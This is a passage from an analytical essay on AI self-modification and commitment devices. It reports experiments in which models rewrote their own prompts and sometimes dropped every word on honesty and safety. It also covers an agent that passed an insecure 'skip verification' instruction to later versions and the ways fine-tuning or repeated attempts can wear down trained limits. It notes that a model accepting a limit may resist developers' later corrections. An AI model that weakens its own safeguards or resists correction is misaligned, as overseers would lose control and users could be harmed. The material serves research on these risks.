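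| Model | Runs in which it stopped | Drafts it rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

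This test is close to that of Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which accepts a successor only if it is at least as good by the agent's present values. GPT-5.1 approved every change it made, but more of them were for the worse than for the better by its own earlier standard. None of the models considered that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance. The formal result that self-modification is harmless assumes an agent that foresees the effects of its changes, and these models often failed to foresee them.

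The values the models wrote down were more stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, and no model gave itself a goal of deceiving people or gaining power. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all the words that had expressed honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty in an earlier prompt. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

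These losses are hard to interpret because Stroganov measured the values stated in the prompts and did not test whether the models acted on them. A model may be as careful as before even if its prompt no longer mentions safety, or may lie even if its prompt still praises honesty. The models also could not change their weights. When Stroganov asked five of them about their values without any rewriting, each gave answers closer to its own later prompts than to the other models' prompts. Each model's prompts may therefore have stayed similar because its weights never changed.

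*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) came closer to testing conduct. Its agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions and read a short statement of values at the start of each. One statement told it to prefer bold changes, and another told it to reuse proven methods. In the main experiments, the surrounding software restored the original statement before every session, so the agent could not drift from it by editing it.

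On one task, a programming-contest problem, Liang and colleagues also let the agent revise its values. With fixed values, the bold agents averaged 571,927 points and the cautious ones 511,544. With editable values, they averaged 557,242 and 536,851. The range across all six groups, which included agents with no values and agents with irrelevant text, shrank to about a third of its size. The revised statements were several times longer than the originals and more specific to the task.

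So a statement of values had less influence on what an agent achieved when the agent could edit it. However, nobody had asked these agents to stay bold or cautious. A cautious agent that finds it loses points by being cautious has learned something about the task, and may be right to change. Liang and colleagues also kept the agent's safety rules fixed, so their results don't show whether it would have weakened those rules if it could.

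Rewritten instructions can also last too long. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of self-improving systems by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with an agent that could edit both a second agent and its own way of making improvements. Misleading test tasks led it to add an instruction to skip checking whether a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. An instruction can therefore bind later versions that have no reason to question it, even when nobody intended the commitment.

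### Limits that developers train in

Developers also use training to try to determine how a model will behave later, which means one agent is binding another. Elster came to think that the framers of a constitution do the same to later generations, who, like the model, did not choose to be bound.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company mostly wants its model Claude to use judgement, and to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules itself. The exceptions are a few things Claude should never do, called hard constraints, which are meant to hold even against an argument that seems persuasive.

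Suppose one such limit forbids helping anyone to make a biological weapon, and a user says he needs the recipe to develop a vaccine before an attack. If Claude weighed this like any other request, its answer would depend on how convincing the story was. With a firm limit, Claude can find the argument interesting, be unable to rebut it, and still refuse. Unlike Holton's smoker, who protects her resolution by not reopening the question, Claude may think about the question as long as it likes, provided that its conclusion doesn't decide what it does.

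The best argument for such a limit resembles den Hartogh's defence of resolve. The developers considered the question in advance and had time to consult others, while the model has to answer within one conversation, perhaps to someone trying to mislead it. Anthropic's further reason, which thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that its efforts to give Claude good enough values may fail.

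Anthropic also explains its reasoning, because it wants Claude to understand the limits and ideally agree with them. If Claude does agree, its commitment is closer to a resolution of its own than to a rule someone else imposed. But the limits matter most if Claude's values have turned out badly, and in that case Anthropic could not rely on Claude's agreement. The training therefore has to make Claude refuse to cross the limits even when it disagrees with them.

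OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces a similar document, the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In March 2026 the Model Spec set out a chain of command that put OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. Businesses and users could not override the firmest rules, but they could change much of the guidance on style, which only set defaults.

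Both companies thus combine firm limits with a good deal of discretion. Their documents are evidence of what they are trying to train, not of whether the training succeeds. Even a very reliable limit may not be reliable enough if people can keep trying to get past it. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

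### Leaving knowledge out

A developer can instead try to remove the option by leaving dangerous material out of training. A model that never learned how to do something can't be talked into doing it, just as Schelling's spy can't reveal names he doesn't know. This protection doesn't depend on the model's values or on how well it judges arguments.

How much protection a developer gets from removing dangerous material from a model's training data depends on what else the model has learned. Suppose a developer removes material on cyberattacks, and the new model scores 80 per cent on a hacking test instead of 90. If the developer's previous model scored 30 per cent, the new one improves by 50 percentage points instead of 60, so the removal prevents a sixth of the improvement.

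Leaving out this knowledge would be a weak form of removal. A drinker who throws away his car keys cannot drive home, but the new model in this example can still do most of the tasks in the test. Breaking into a computer requires much the same knowledge as programming one, so a model that is good at programming can probably work out much of what its developers omitted. Omission should work better for knowledge that is hard to derive from anything else, such as the details of a laboratory procedure.

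A model that lacks certain knowledge can't use it even when there is a good reason to. A company that wants to test its own defences gets less help from such a model, even if it can prove its intentions are good. A model that has the knowledge but is trained to limit its use can make exceptions for such cases, but an attacker can pretend to qualify for them.

### What further training can undo

Anyone who can train a model further can try to remove a limit by training the model on examples of crossing it. A limit can also weaken unintentionally. Pu and colleagues point to evidence that even benign fine-tuning can make a model less safe. A firm that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about insurance might therefore weaken an unrelated limit, and not notice because it tests only the insurance answers.

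Omitted knowledge is unlikely to return in this way, since a file of insurance questions contains nothing about breaking into computers. But anyone who has the missing material can train the model on it. If the developer has published the model's weights, this could be almost anyone with enough computing power. A model that can search the web may not need retraining, because it can look up what it needs during the task, much as Schelling's smoker ground up his cigarettes and then went out to find a shop.

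The two methods also have different effects on a model that helps to train itself or its successor. A model that accepts a limit has some reason to refuse to remove it, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents refuse to replace their utility functions. This is useful if the limit is good, but a problem if the developers later want to correct it. A model that merely lacks some knowledge has no such reason to stay ignorant. If someone asks it to become better at security work and lets it choose its own training data, it may choose the material that its developers left out. The developers could train it to avoid that material, but the omission would then be only as secure as this added limit.
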